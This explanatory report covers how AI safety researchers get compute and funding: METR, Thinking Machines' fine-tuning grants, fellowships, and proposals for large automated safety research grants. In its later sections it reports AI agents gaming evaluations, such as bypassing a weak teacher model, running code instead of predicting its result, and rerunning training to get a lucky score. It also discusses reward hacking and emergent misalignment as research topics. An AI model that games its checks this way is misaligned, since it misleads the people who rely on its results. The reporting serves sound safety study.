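METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests the most advanced AI agents and assesses whether their developers could lose control of them. Its work would lose credibility if readers thought the developers had paid for a good result. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals. However, it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens.

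METR has become stricter about donations from AI companies' employees. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR no longer accepts any donation made or directed by an employee of a leading AI company, according to its *Why donate?*. The restriction matters more as AI companies' shares become valuable and their staff have more money to donate.

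METR's position on free tokens hasn't changed in the same way. Barnes named free model access as one of METR's conflicting incentives, and pointed out that several companies provided it even when METR wasn't evaluating one of their models. There is a reasonable case for treating tokens differently from cash, since METR can't pay salaries with them and has to use a company's model to test it. The case is weaker for tokens used in METR's general research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for with donations.

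METR could probably pay for many of its tests on released models. Running Claude Fable 5.2 ten times on each of 200 tasks, with 50 steps per run, would cost about $43,000 at list prices without caching and perhaps $6,000 with it. METR's longest tasks would cost more, but a foundation that can give Epoch $600,000 for compute could cover many of them. METR gives no dollar value for its free tokens, so it's impossible to say how much refusing them would cost.

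METR would still depend on the companies if it refused their free tokens, because it also needs access that it can't buy. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight. METR can learn much more this way than through an API, but it also has more to lose if Anthropic ends the arrangement, and no donor could replace that access.

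METR has criticised Anthropic despite receiving free tokens from it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked a way AI could substantially speed up AI research.

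Anthropic gave METR employee-level access five months after the review, which is good evidence that a recipient can publish serious criticism and keep working with the company. But METR is unusually well protected by its many donors, its public policy on conflicts of interest and a reputation that Anthropic benefits from being associated with. A graduate student with $1,000 in credits has none of these protections, and a company could decline the student's next application without anyone noticing.

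## Thinking Machines' fine-tuning credits

On 24 August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, offered safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service. Unlike ordinary API credits, these pay for retraining a model. They are for research on open-weight models, according to Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The maximum is 50 times OpenAI's and the same as Anthropic's largest award for scientists in other fields.

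### How the service works

Fine-tuning a large model normally means renting GPUs, installing training software, dividing the model among the chips and restarting the job when something fails. Thinking Machines handles all of this for users of Tinker. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains that users write a short Python program that runs on a laptop and sends instructions to the company's machines.

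Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a model to give bad medical advice also makes it dishonest about other subjects. The program would go through these steps:

1. It chooses a model and attaches a new set of LoRA parameters, called an adapter, which stays on the company's servers.
2. It sends a batch of example conversations with the command `forward_backward`. Tinker runs the model on them, measures the error with a formula the researcher has chosen, and calculates how each adapter parameter should change to reduce it.
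3. It sends `optim_step`, which makes those changes, and then returns to step 2 with the next batch.
4. Every so often it sends `sample`, which makes the partly trained model answer new questions, so the researcher can see when the dishonesty appears.
5. It sends `save_state` to store the result.

In reinforcement learning, the program first calls `sample` to collect the model's attempts at a task. The researcher's own code gives each attempt a score, and the program sends both back for training.

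OpenAI's older fine-tuning service accepted a researcher's data but trained on it with OpenAI's own algorithm. Tinker's commands are flexible enough for most common training methods, according to Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*. Redwood expected Tinker to lead to more safety papers that use reinforcement learning on big models. Redwood had received early access to Tinker in return for bug reports.

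Tinker's customers use LoRA, which trains only small adapters, so many customers can share one copy of a large model and Tinker can process their requests together. This saves a lot of computing, but customers cannot retrain all of a model's parameters. Thinking Machines argues that LoRA works just as well as full retraining for many purposes. A study of safeguards may need full retraining, because an attacker who has downloaded a model can retrain all of it.

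### Which models, and what researchers can take away

In mid-November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed models from seven families: Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek from China, Nvidia's Nemotron, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and the company's own Inkling. The smallest has 4 billion parameters and the largest, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, has 2.8 trillion.

The newest Inkling model, Inkling 2 Small, came out on 5 November. It would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the company released its weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

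Researchers can download the adapters they train and use them on other machines. They can also publish a trained model within Tinker so that other users can load it, according to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*. This would suit an experiment in which one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another team tries to find it.

Tinker's main commands don't give access to a model's internal signals. Redwood named research on model internals as the main kind of work that needs more direct access. Researchers can get that access by downloading the adapter and loading it with the public model on rented GPUs, but Tinker credits don't cover the rental. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters and takes up 1,188 gigabytes, so it needs a machine with eight B200s, which costs about $54 an hour at Lambda's October rate.

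At launch, Inkling 2 Small was available only through Tinker, and users couldn't download their trained versions. Thinking Machines planned to release the weights a week later, after outside safety tests, according to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents hosted fine-tuning as a useful stage before full release, because the company can still monitor users, keep some safeguards in place and withdraw access.

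Thinking Machines retired 19 models from the service on 12 June 2026, including every Llama model, and scheduled three more for retirement on 23 October. Anyone can still download the original models, but repeating an old experiment outside the service requires GPUs.

### What $50,000 buys

The table shows the cost of training four models on the 50-million-token dataset used in the earlier examples. The Tinker prices are from mid-November.

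| Model | One run on Tinker | Runs for $50,000 | One run on rented GPUs | All the runs on rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $22 | 2,272 | $5 | $10,900 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $205 | 243 | $16 | $3,900 |
| Inkling 2 Small | $75 | 666 | $28 | $18,700 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $330 | 151 | $28 | $4,200 |

The rental costs are rough estimates at Lambda's October prices. LoRA takes about four arithmetic operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six, because the original parameters don't change. The estimates for the two smaller models assume one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. The two larger models use only 17 billion of their parameters for each token, but all of them have to be in memory. The estimates for these models assume eight B200s running at 10% of peak, since this kind of model is harder to train efficiently.

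On these assumptions, $50,000 of credits replaces between $4,000 and $19,000 of GPU time. The real saving is larger, because the estimates leave out idle hours, failed runs and time spent getting the code to work. Qwen3.8-27B also barely fits on one H100, and splitting it across two might double the cost. Even with these added costs, a group with a good engineer and a steady stream of experiments would do better with $50,000 in cash. Huynh similarly estimated that Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models, but found it cheap for large models that use only part of their parameters at a time.

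Tinker's advantage is greatest for models that few outside groups could otherwise train. One run on Kimi-K3.1-Pro costs $1,600, so the credits pay for 31 runs. The model takes up 5,600 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so holding it with some memory to spare would take about 80 linked H100s. Lambda rents linked H100s for at least two weeks, so the shortest rental of 80 would cost about $166,000.

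The earlier experiment, with 60 ordinary fine-tuning runs, would cost $4,500 on Inkling 2 Small, so the credits would cover 11 experiments of that size. Reinforcement learning costs more per run. If each training step uses 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, and each attempt has a 500-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer, a step costs about $6. A 200-step run then costs about $1,200, and the credits would cover 41 of them.

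Training on long agent tasks would cost more. Inkling 2 Small generated about 150,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. With attempts that long, one training step would cost about $614, partly because Tinker charges twice as much to train this model on long texts. The $50,000 would cover 81 steps, less than half of one run.

### What the company wanted to fund

Thinking Machines suggested several research directions and welcomed proposals outside them. Some concern open-weight models, which anyone can retrain to stop refusing harmful requests. The company wanted safeguards that survive both this kind of attack and ordinary later training, which can weaken them by accident. It asked for tests against kinds of attack that the safeguard's designers hadn't trained it to resist. It would also consider evidence that lasting safeguards are impossible a useful result.

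Safeguards matter less if a model never learned the dangerous knowledge, so another suggestion was to build classifiers that remove hazardous material from training data without also removing much ordinary science. Researchers can't repeat a model's initial training on Tinker, but they could fine-tune a model on the text that passes the filter and measure which dangerous skills it still picks up. A related proposal was to train models in skills that help defenders, such as finding and repairing software flaws, and check how much the training also helps attackers.

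The call also covered how training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in 2025, models trained to write insecure code also became hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations. Thinking Machines wanted to know when this happens and whether harmless-looking data could accidentally cause it. It also wanted to know more about reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, including whether early signs can predict it.

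The last direction was estimating the risk of a model after its release. The risk depends on how much time, data and effort an attacker needs to remove the safeguards, and on what the model makes possible that existing tools don't. Fine-tuning helps because it can show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has learned not to use it.

### Selection and awards

Applicants had until 25 September to send a one-page summary and the team's CVs. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* gives four selection criteria:

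- relevance to important problems in the safety of open or closed models
- feasibility with the proposed plan, resources and team
- for evaluations, whether the measurements capture what they claim to
- how easily other people can use and reproduce the method

The criteria didn't include financial need, so a well-equipped laboratory could compete on equal terms with someone who had no GPUs. Independent researchers could apply, but government employees couldn't apply unless they worked at an academic institution, so AISI's own staff were ineligible.

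Thinking Machines promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline, while AISI took five months to announce its awards. Successful applicants would get up to six months of support, with regular check-ins. By early December the company had not announced any recipients or results. It had up to 30 days to issue credits after a recipient accepted and sent the paperwork, so some projects may have been running for only a month.

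An earlier programme gives a little evidence about what Tinker credits can produce, though the examples below are useful methods rather than safety results. The programme offered research grants starting at $5,000 and $250 per student for university courses, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. Work by grantees and early customers inspired some of the training recipes that the company now publishes, including one for models that forecast events and one for teaching a model new skills over time, according to Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

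### What each side gets

The credits bring Thinking Machines new users for a service it sells. Its prices also encourage researchers to work on its own newest model. Training Inkling 2 Small costs less than a quarter as much as training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, although both use 17 billion parameters per token. The company was more generous with research closer to its products. In May, its *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) had offered grants of $100,000 in cash plus $25,000 in credits for work on real-time interaction between people and AI. The safety grants include no cash, so recipients need other funding for salaries.

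The company also wants to release more powerful open-weight models and expects better defences to make this possible. Safety researchers can share that aim, but the company would obviously prefer some findings to others.

Thinking Machines has some control over what its grant recipients publish. Its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require them to get written approval before publishing work that mentions the company or that uses or builds on its materials. Those materials include components of its services, so the rule could cover almost any paper that relies on Tinker. The terms set no deadline for a decision and don't limit the grounds for refusal. Anthropic's agreement with the three groups that studied Claude conversations was much narrower.

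Recipients also give Thinking Machines a permanent licence to use their papers and datasets for any legal purpose, including training its models, whereas the company promises ordinary customers that it will never train on their content. Anything a recipient shares with others must carry an open licence, which is awkward for recipients who want to share hazardous text they have collected with only a few trusted groups.

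In return, researchers can check the company's safety claims. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing the first Inkling models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It based this on its own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and versions of the models it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the larger model's documentation much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies, with almost nothing of interest about its training data. An outside group could repeat the fine-tuning with different data and more effort, and might find a danger the company missed.

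That group would benefit from settling its publication rights before accepting the credits. A separate agreement with a recipient's organisation can override the standard terms, which helps universities with legal staff more than independent researchers. Someone who downloads Inkling and rents GPUs doesn't need the grant programme's approval to publish.

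## Compute tied to a fellowship or a workplace

Thinking Machines' safety grants cover training runs but not living expenses. A fellowship covers both for a few months, and applicants don't need to already have a grant, a university post or an employer.

The Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, both provide compute as part of a fellowship. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, offers grants, office space and local computing at its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* in San Francisco and Berlin.

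| | Anthropic Fellows Program | MATS | Foresight hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per person | about $15,000 a month | up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work (winter 2027) | – |
| Length | 4 months | 12 weeks | varies by project |
| Places | over 200 since early 2025 | about 120 (summer 2026) | – |
| Applicants | – | 2,203 (summer 2026) | – |
| Who chooses the question | mentors pitch, fellows choose | depends on the mentor | applicants, within set themes |
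| Afterwards | possible extension | extension of 6 to 12 months, with compute | – |

### Anthropic's fellowship

Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for compute, or about $60,000 over the four-month fellowship. It offered the same amount to the fellows who started in May and July 2026, along with a stipend of $3,850 a week, so the compute is worth nearly as much as the fellow's pay. At Lambda's October rate, $15,000 a month is enough to rent almost five H100s continuously. The four-month total is 60 times OpenAI's largest credit award and more than four times the value of an equal share of the CAIS cluster for a year.

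According to Anthropic, fellows mainly use open-weight models and public APIs rather than the company's internal systems. This makes their experiments easier for outsiders to repeat, but most fellows don't get the kind of access that METR has.

Anthropic began the programme as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic has set aside over $12 million for their compute, assuming each of them had today's budget. It doesn't publish the number of applicants.

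Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, but they must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, recruits the fellows and hosts some of them. For its own Astra fellowship, Constellation also budgets about $15,000 a month for each person doing experiments.

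Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. The projects have to fit the company's research priorities. Anthropic may extend a fellowship, but it doesn't offer compute to people who have left.

### MATS

MATS has quickly raised its compute budget per fellow. Each fellow had $1,000 a week from January to March 2026, according to *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (Kane, 2026), a participant's account. MATS advertised the same rate for the summer, or $12,000 over 12 weeks, but then doubled it to encourage more ambitious projects. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month, or up to about $44,000 over 12 weeks. That is nearly four times what Kane's cohort had and more than twice the new fellows' stipend.

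At $2,000 a week each, the 120 MATS fellows in summer 2026 could spend a total of $2.9 million on compute, slightly more than CAIS spent on its whole cluster in 2023. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year.

How much fellows spend depends on the kind of experiment. Kane and a teammate asked for $3,000 on top of their budgets, while a few fellows doing reinforcement learning each spent $40,000 or more in three months. Before the fellowship, Kane thought an ordinary salary could cover the cost of experiments, but came to think that serious work needs funding.

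MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, or 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short and then scored the others. For experimental research, by far the most popular track, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. The 804 people who reached the last stage applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. In summer 2022, MATS accepted 33% of applicants, according to a comment on the forum post *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

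None of the scored components of the MATS application concerns compute. AISI's reviewers asked whether a team needed its resources, but MATS applicants don't have to know what an experiment costs, and Kane had never used a GPU before starting.

Mentors differ in how much they decide about fellows' projects. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a group in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere share applicants and pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. The mentors of a group building cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and leave the tactics to fellows. Kane's mentors encouraged fellows to pursue their own ideas, and the team spent about five of the 12 weeks exploring before settling on a project.

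Most fellows keep their compute for longer than 12 weeks. They can apply for an extension of six to 12 months, during which MATS promises a stipend, housing and compute, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Applicants need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their work so far without knowing whose it is. MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants, and about 75% of all fellows continue, according to MATS (2026). After the extension, fellows need a job or a grant that comes with compute.

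### Foresight's hubs

Foresight Institute's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* announced the hubs for early 2026 as a response to the concentration of compute, talent and decision-making in AI. At first, researchers could apply for free compute or office space without receiving a grant, according to the institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*. The call that closed on 31 October 2026 still let them request compute alone or with a desk and a grant, typically of $30,000 to $100,000. But Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a hub, regularly or for concentrated periods, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases.

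Foresight doesn't publish the number of GPUs or a budget per person, so the amount of compute is unclear. It was still building the San Francisco system when that hub opened, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*, and its job advertisement *Systems Administrator & Compute Support* sought a part-time contractor to look after the machines. This suggests a fairly small installation. Local machines could still be useful to someone who doesn't want to send private data to a cloud company.

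Foresight's staff read the proposals and pass strong ones to technical advisers. After the advisers' review, the institute may follow up with questions or a short call. Decisions take about three months, so applicants in the October round can expect an answer around the end of January. Applicants propose their own research question and aren't assigned a mentor.

The themes are narrow, however. The call covers computing that individuals or communities own, better coordination between people and AI systems, and the use of AI in fields such as nanotechnology and brain emulation. A project to detect hidden goals in language models might not fit any of these. Grantees must also publish their code, data and results openly, which could rule out work with hazardous material. Foresight doesn't say how long a project can use its machines.

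### What comes with the compute

A new researcher can waste a large compute budget or barely use it. Kane began by running experiments overnight, then realised that renting 32 GPUs for half an hour cost the same as renting two for eight hours. Both use 16 GPU-hours, which cost about $69 at Lambda's rate for an H100, but with 32 GPUs Kane could look at the results and start another experiment the same morning. A researcher who owns two GPUs can't do this. However, Kane's data was stored in one data centre, which didn't always have enough free GPUs to rent.

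MATS employs people to deal with such problems. According to *Compute Administrator (Berkeley)*, a MATS job advertisement from May 2026, they open accounts with GPU and API providers, top up balances and warn fellows who are close to overspending. They also help with jobs on MATS's own cluster and take turns being on call at weekends. The advertised salary is $130,000 to $200,000, as much as the compute budgets of three to five technical fellows in the winter cohort.

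Supervisors and colleagues can also help researchers save compute, which API credits alone don't do. MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Kane sometimes learned at these meetings that a full day's work could never have succeeded, which was discouraging but better than continuing for another week. Kane also avoided two dead ends because other fellows happened to know that someone else was already pursuing the same idea.

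The main drawbacks for fellows are time and disruption. MATS pays for travel and housing but expects most people to come to Berkeley or London, and it can help with visas only for the US. Kane came from Cape Town. Another fellow spent 35 to 40 hours on the MATS application and then gave up a place on a master's course at Carnegie Mellon, according to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. The fellow wrote about 4,500 words for nine groups of mentors, eight of which rejected the application.

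Twelve weeks is also very little time for a research project. A fellow whose first idea fails in week six has to find a smaller question or rely on an extension. The schedule favours experiments that give results within days and makes it hard to take on projects that need months of data collection or a long training run.

The host's influence on the research matters more at Anthropic than at MATS, because Anthropic sells the kind of models that fellows study. Anthropic also supplies the mentors, the list of topics and often the fellow's next job. A fellow who disagrees with the company's approach to safety can propose changes to a project but can't easily spend the $60,000 on a different research agenda. MATS is a separate nonprofit. Many of its mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but fellows can also apply to mentors at independent organisations such as Redwood Research.

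### Papers and jobs

Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at the company. The call for the May and July 2026 cohorts gave higher figures, with over 80% producing papers and over 40% receiving a job offer. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some papers are never published or not published yet, some people turn down offers, and recent fellows have had less time to finish. The programme may also have become less selective as it grew.

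MATS reports 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, or about one for every three alumni. It says 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and 10% of alumni have co-founded a startup in the field. In an internal analysis, MATS (2026) warns that its alumni survey is voluntary and that more successful alumni are more likely to respond, so estimates based on it are probably too high.

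Some of these people would have done well without a fellowship. The applicant who turned down Carnegie Mellon had already written three research papers and was interning at a large technology company. But selection is imprecise. In the internal analysis, the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. These figures understate the link because MATS has ratings only for the people it accepted, but it probably still rejected many applicants who would have done just as well. Following applicants who narrowly missed a place would test the programme better than counting the successes of those who got one.

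One of the best-known projects from Anthropic's programme is a study of subliminal learning by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues. They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, although the training data never mentioned owls. The same method passed on misaligned behaviour, even after the researchers had rigorously filtered the data. It worked only when both models had started as copies of the same base model. Developers often train new models on text generated by older ones, and checking that text for harmful content may not be enough to prevent misaligned behaviour from being passed on. By January 2026 Cloud was working at Anthropic and was one of Kane's mentors at MATS.

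Anthropic doesn't state how much compute the study used in its description of the work, but a similar experiment needn't be expensive. Training the second model on 10,000 number sequences of 100 tokens each, ten times over, would use 10 million tokens. This would cost about $4.40 on Tinker with Qwen3-8B, or $66 with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. A hundred runs on the larger model would cost $6,600, about a ninth of a fellow's budget, not counting the cost of generating the numbers and testing the results. These figures also leave out any other ideas a team tried first, and the number of those is unknown. Kane would like researchers to report the total compute behind each paper, including the early experiments that led to the main result.

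## Large grants for automated safety research

The MATS fellows who spent $40,000 on compute in three months were unusual. Researchers have to design, set up and interpret each experiment, which limits how much compute one person can use. AI agents could loosen this limit. If agents can do research, money for compute pays for labour as well as experiments, and a small team might be able to use millions of dollars' worth. Some people in the field now want single projects to have compute budgets of $100 million, about 36 times what CAIS spent on its whole cluster in 2023.

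### What an hour of AI research costs

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research imagined AI systems about as productive as a top researcher at a leading AI company, with many thousands of copies running at once. Each copy would be only about as capable as one human, so people should be able to monitor and control it.

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme show roughly what automated safety research costs. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model only matched its weak teacher, and 1 if it performed as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven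 days of adjusting existing methods. The agents came up with their own ideas, tested them and shared the results on a forum. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97. The tokens and training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents retrain small open-weight models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. An agent cost about $4 an hour in API queries, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. The $4 excludes the H200 on which each agent trained its models, and renting one full-time at Nebius's November price would raise the total to $9.40 an hour. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, so an attempt would cost at most about $2,300 at that rate.

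The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favors the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

At $22 an hour, $100 million buys about 4.5 million agent-hours, as many hours as 2,270 people work in a year. The same money would employ about 330 people for a year at $150 an hour. But an agent-hour is worth less than this comparison suggests when the work has no automatic score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the first study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the main difficulty to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from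 the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the broader assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI systems become more capable.

Both studies needed far less than $100 million. The first cost less than a third of one Anthropic fellow's compute budget, and its agents had almost reached the maximum score, so spending more on the same test would have achieved very little. A funder would want evidence that more money improves the results before paying for a project thousands of times larger.

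### The proposal for $100 million grants

Hobbhahn suggested a way to get that evidence in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, posted on 3 April 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He argued that very powerful AI may arrive soon, so funders should spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years. In 2025, the head of Manifund estimated that the field spent about $100 million to $500 million a year. Hobbhahn supported higher salaries and faster growth for existing organisations, but didn't think these could absorb enough money in time.

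The proposed grant has three funding stages. Hobbhahn offered the amounts as examples, and the actual amounts would vary with the size of the team and how promising the project looked.

| Stage | Total grant | Compute | Staff and other costs | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the method scales | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | 60% |
| Scale it up | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | 71% |
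| Scale it up again | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | 93% |

Compute costs grow 33-fold between the first stage and the last, while the other costs quadruple, as one would expect if the agents do most of the additional work. At Lambda's October rate, $100 million would rent about 2,660 H100s continuously for a year, half as many chips as Isambard-AI has. Much of the money would probably go to API queries instead.

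A project moves to the next stage by meeting a condition that the funder and the researchers agree on in advance. By default, the condition is based on a graph that plots a measure of safety against the money spent on the method. The measure might be the number of distinct, serious faults that the agents find in a model and a human expert confirms. To move from the second stage to the third, the researchers might have to add four points to the graph that show little or no sign of diminishing returns.

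Suppose a project finds 10 faults for $100,000, 30 for $300,000 and 100 for $1 million. If the trend continues, it would find 10,000 for $100 million. Another project might find 10, 20 and 30 faults for the same three amounts. Each roughly threefold increase in spending adds only 10 faults, so going from $10 million to $100 million would add about 20. Both projects find more faults as spending rises, but only the first has a good case for a larger grant. Funding it would still be a risk, because a project that has finished the second stage has spent $13 million on compute, and nobody knows whether the trend will hold at $100 million.

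Funding projects in stages limits the cost of failure. A project that stops after the first stage costs $5 million, and one that stops after the second costs $19 million, compared with $127 million for all three. If a funder started ten projects, of which three reached the second stage and one reached the third, it would spend $200 million. Almost two-thirds of that would go to the one project that met every condition.

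Agreeing in advance also helps the researchers. They know what result will bring more money, and Hobbhahn wants the funder to pay quickly once they have it, with perhaps only a few months between the second and third stages. A researcher with yearly gifts from Schmidt Sciences has to show enough progress each year but isn't offered a tenfold increase in budget.

Nonprofits, universities and companies could apply. A company could spend its grant only on the agreed project and would have to publish enough detail for the public to benefit. After the last stage, every recipient would have to publish its results. It could then help AI companies adopt the method, turn the project into a business or try to expand it to $1 billion.

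Hobbhahn wanted funders to announce such grants publicly, because researchers had learned to expect caution and wouldn't think of asking for so much. People with the entrepreneurial skills to run a project of this size also have other attractive options. Hobbhahn had already pitched the idea to several funders. Apollo could itself benefit, since it is pursuing a line of research that Hobbhahn considers one of the best candidates for a grant and is building a product around that research.

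### Could the researchers game the measure?

The design depends on the graph, but a measure often stops tracking what people care about once they start aiming for it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Hobbhahn accepts that this might affect every measure the grants use. If it does, Hobbhahn argues, the failure would be informative and the funder should probably stop the programme.

That reply works only if somebody notices, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why they might not. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous AI system to see whether it behaves badly, so they have to rely on indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. Human judgement is unreliable here, and training an agent on human approval teaches it to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are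 the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Larger budgets for automated safety research could make a funder far too confident in its conclusions if the funder treats each study as independent. Ten thousand agent-written studies may look like overwhelming evidence, but copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

The two studies contain small examples of these problems. In the first, the agents were supposed to get a strong model to learn from a weak one. On maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. Another agent was supposed to predict whether code would work, but ran it to find out. Anthropic caught and disqualified both. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement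 was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent retrained the same model to try to get a better score by chance. A team of humans could similarly produce a misleading graph, without intending fraud, by repeating noisy experiments and plotting the best results.

Their study also shows how a measure can miss a side effect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions. But the winning methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed the check because, with 200 test questions, it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A graph that tracked safety alone would have shown only the methods' gains.

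Chen and colleagues kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents, and the agents' leading methods beat the original models on all ten hidden tests. The researchers also tried the methods on larger models and in open-ended conversations. A funder could take similar precautions by keeping its own test and running it before each new stage, or by paying another organisation to look for cases where the result fails. These precautions make the grants fairly promising for faults that researchers already know how to measure. They help much less with dangers that nobody has a good test for, which may be the most important ones.

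### Capabilities, isolation and other uses of the money

A system that does good safety research might also be good at making AI more powerful. Hobbhahn concedes this for the most ambitious kind of project, in which agents learn to reason about problems with no clear right answer. But AI companies' alignment plans already rely on automated research, so somebody will probably build such systems anyway, and some of the progress would be specific to safety. Hobbhahn says these recipients should be careful about what they publish and willing to stop if their work helps capabilities more than safety.

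These rules are hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. Every recipient must publish in useful detail, but these recipients may need to withhold the most useful details. A team with $100 million at stake would also be a poor judge of whether to shut down its own project. A funder could reduce this problem by agreeing at the start on a test for effects on capabilities and having someone else run it.

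A commenter on Hobbhahn's post supported spending on this scale but worried that each organisation would work alone to improve its own measure. The commenter thought small teams would get further by collaborating openly with universities, companies and independent researchers. Results from the agents themselves weakly support this. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where five agents shared their findings, the agents closed about 17% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23%. The researchers ran each version only once, and agents sharing a forum are very different from organisations sharing their work. Still, Hobbhahn's design does not require recipients to publish until after the last stage, by which time other groups may have spent money repeating the same mistakes. Requiring publication after every stage would be an easy improvement.

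The largest grant could instead pay for about 180 projects of the average size in AISI's Alignment Project. One commenter argued that $100 million is such a large share of all funding for reducing extreme risks from AI that a project receiving it would have to solve a substantial part of the problem to count as a success. Finding thousands of faults might not meet that standard if they were all variations on a few known ones.

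Another commenter replied that the big funders have enough money to pay for these grants without taking anything from existing organisations. A third pointed out that funders also need people to assess grants. Coefficient Giving agrees that staff time is its main limit, but a shortage of staff can also favour large grants, because assessing one grant of $108 million takes much less work than assessing 2,160 grants of $50,000. A funder with too few staff might choose the large grant because it is easier to administer, even when the small ones would achieve more.

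### Resolution's $160 million grant

Three months after Hobbhahn's post, an organisation called Resolution received a grant of this size. Geoffrey Irving, until then chief scientist at AISI, founded it in June 2026 under the name Sequent, with colleagues from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. In the week of 10 July, Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

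Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organisation needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers and for shared services that the field relies on. Coefficient is the only funder for now. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

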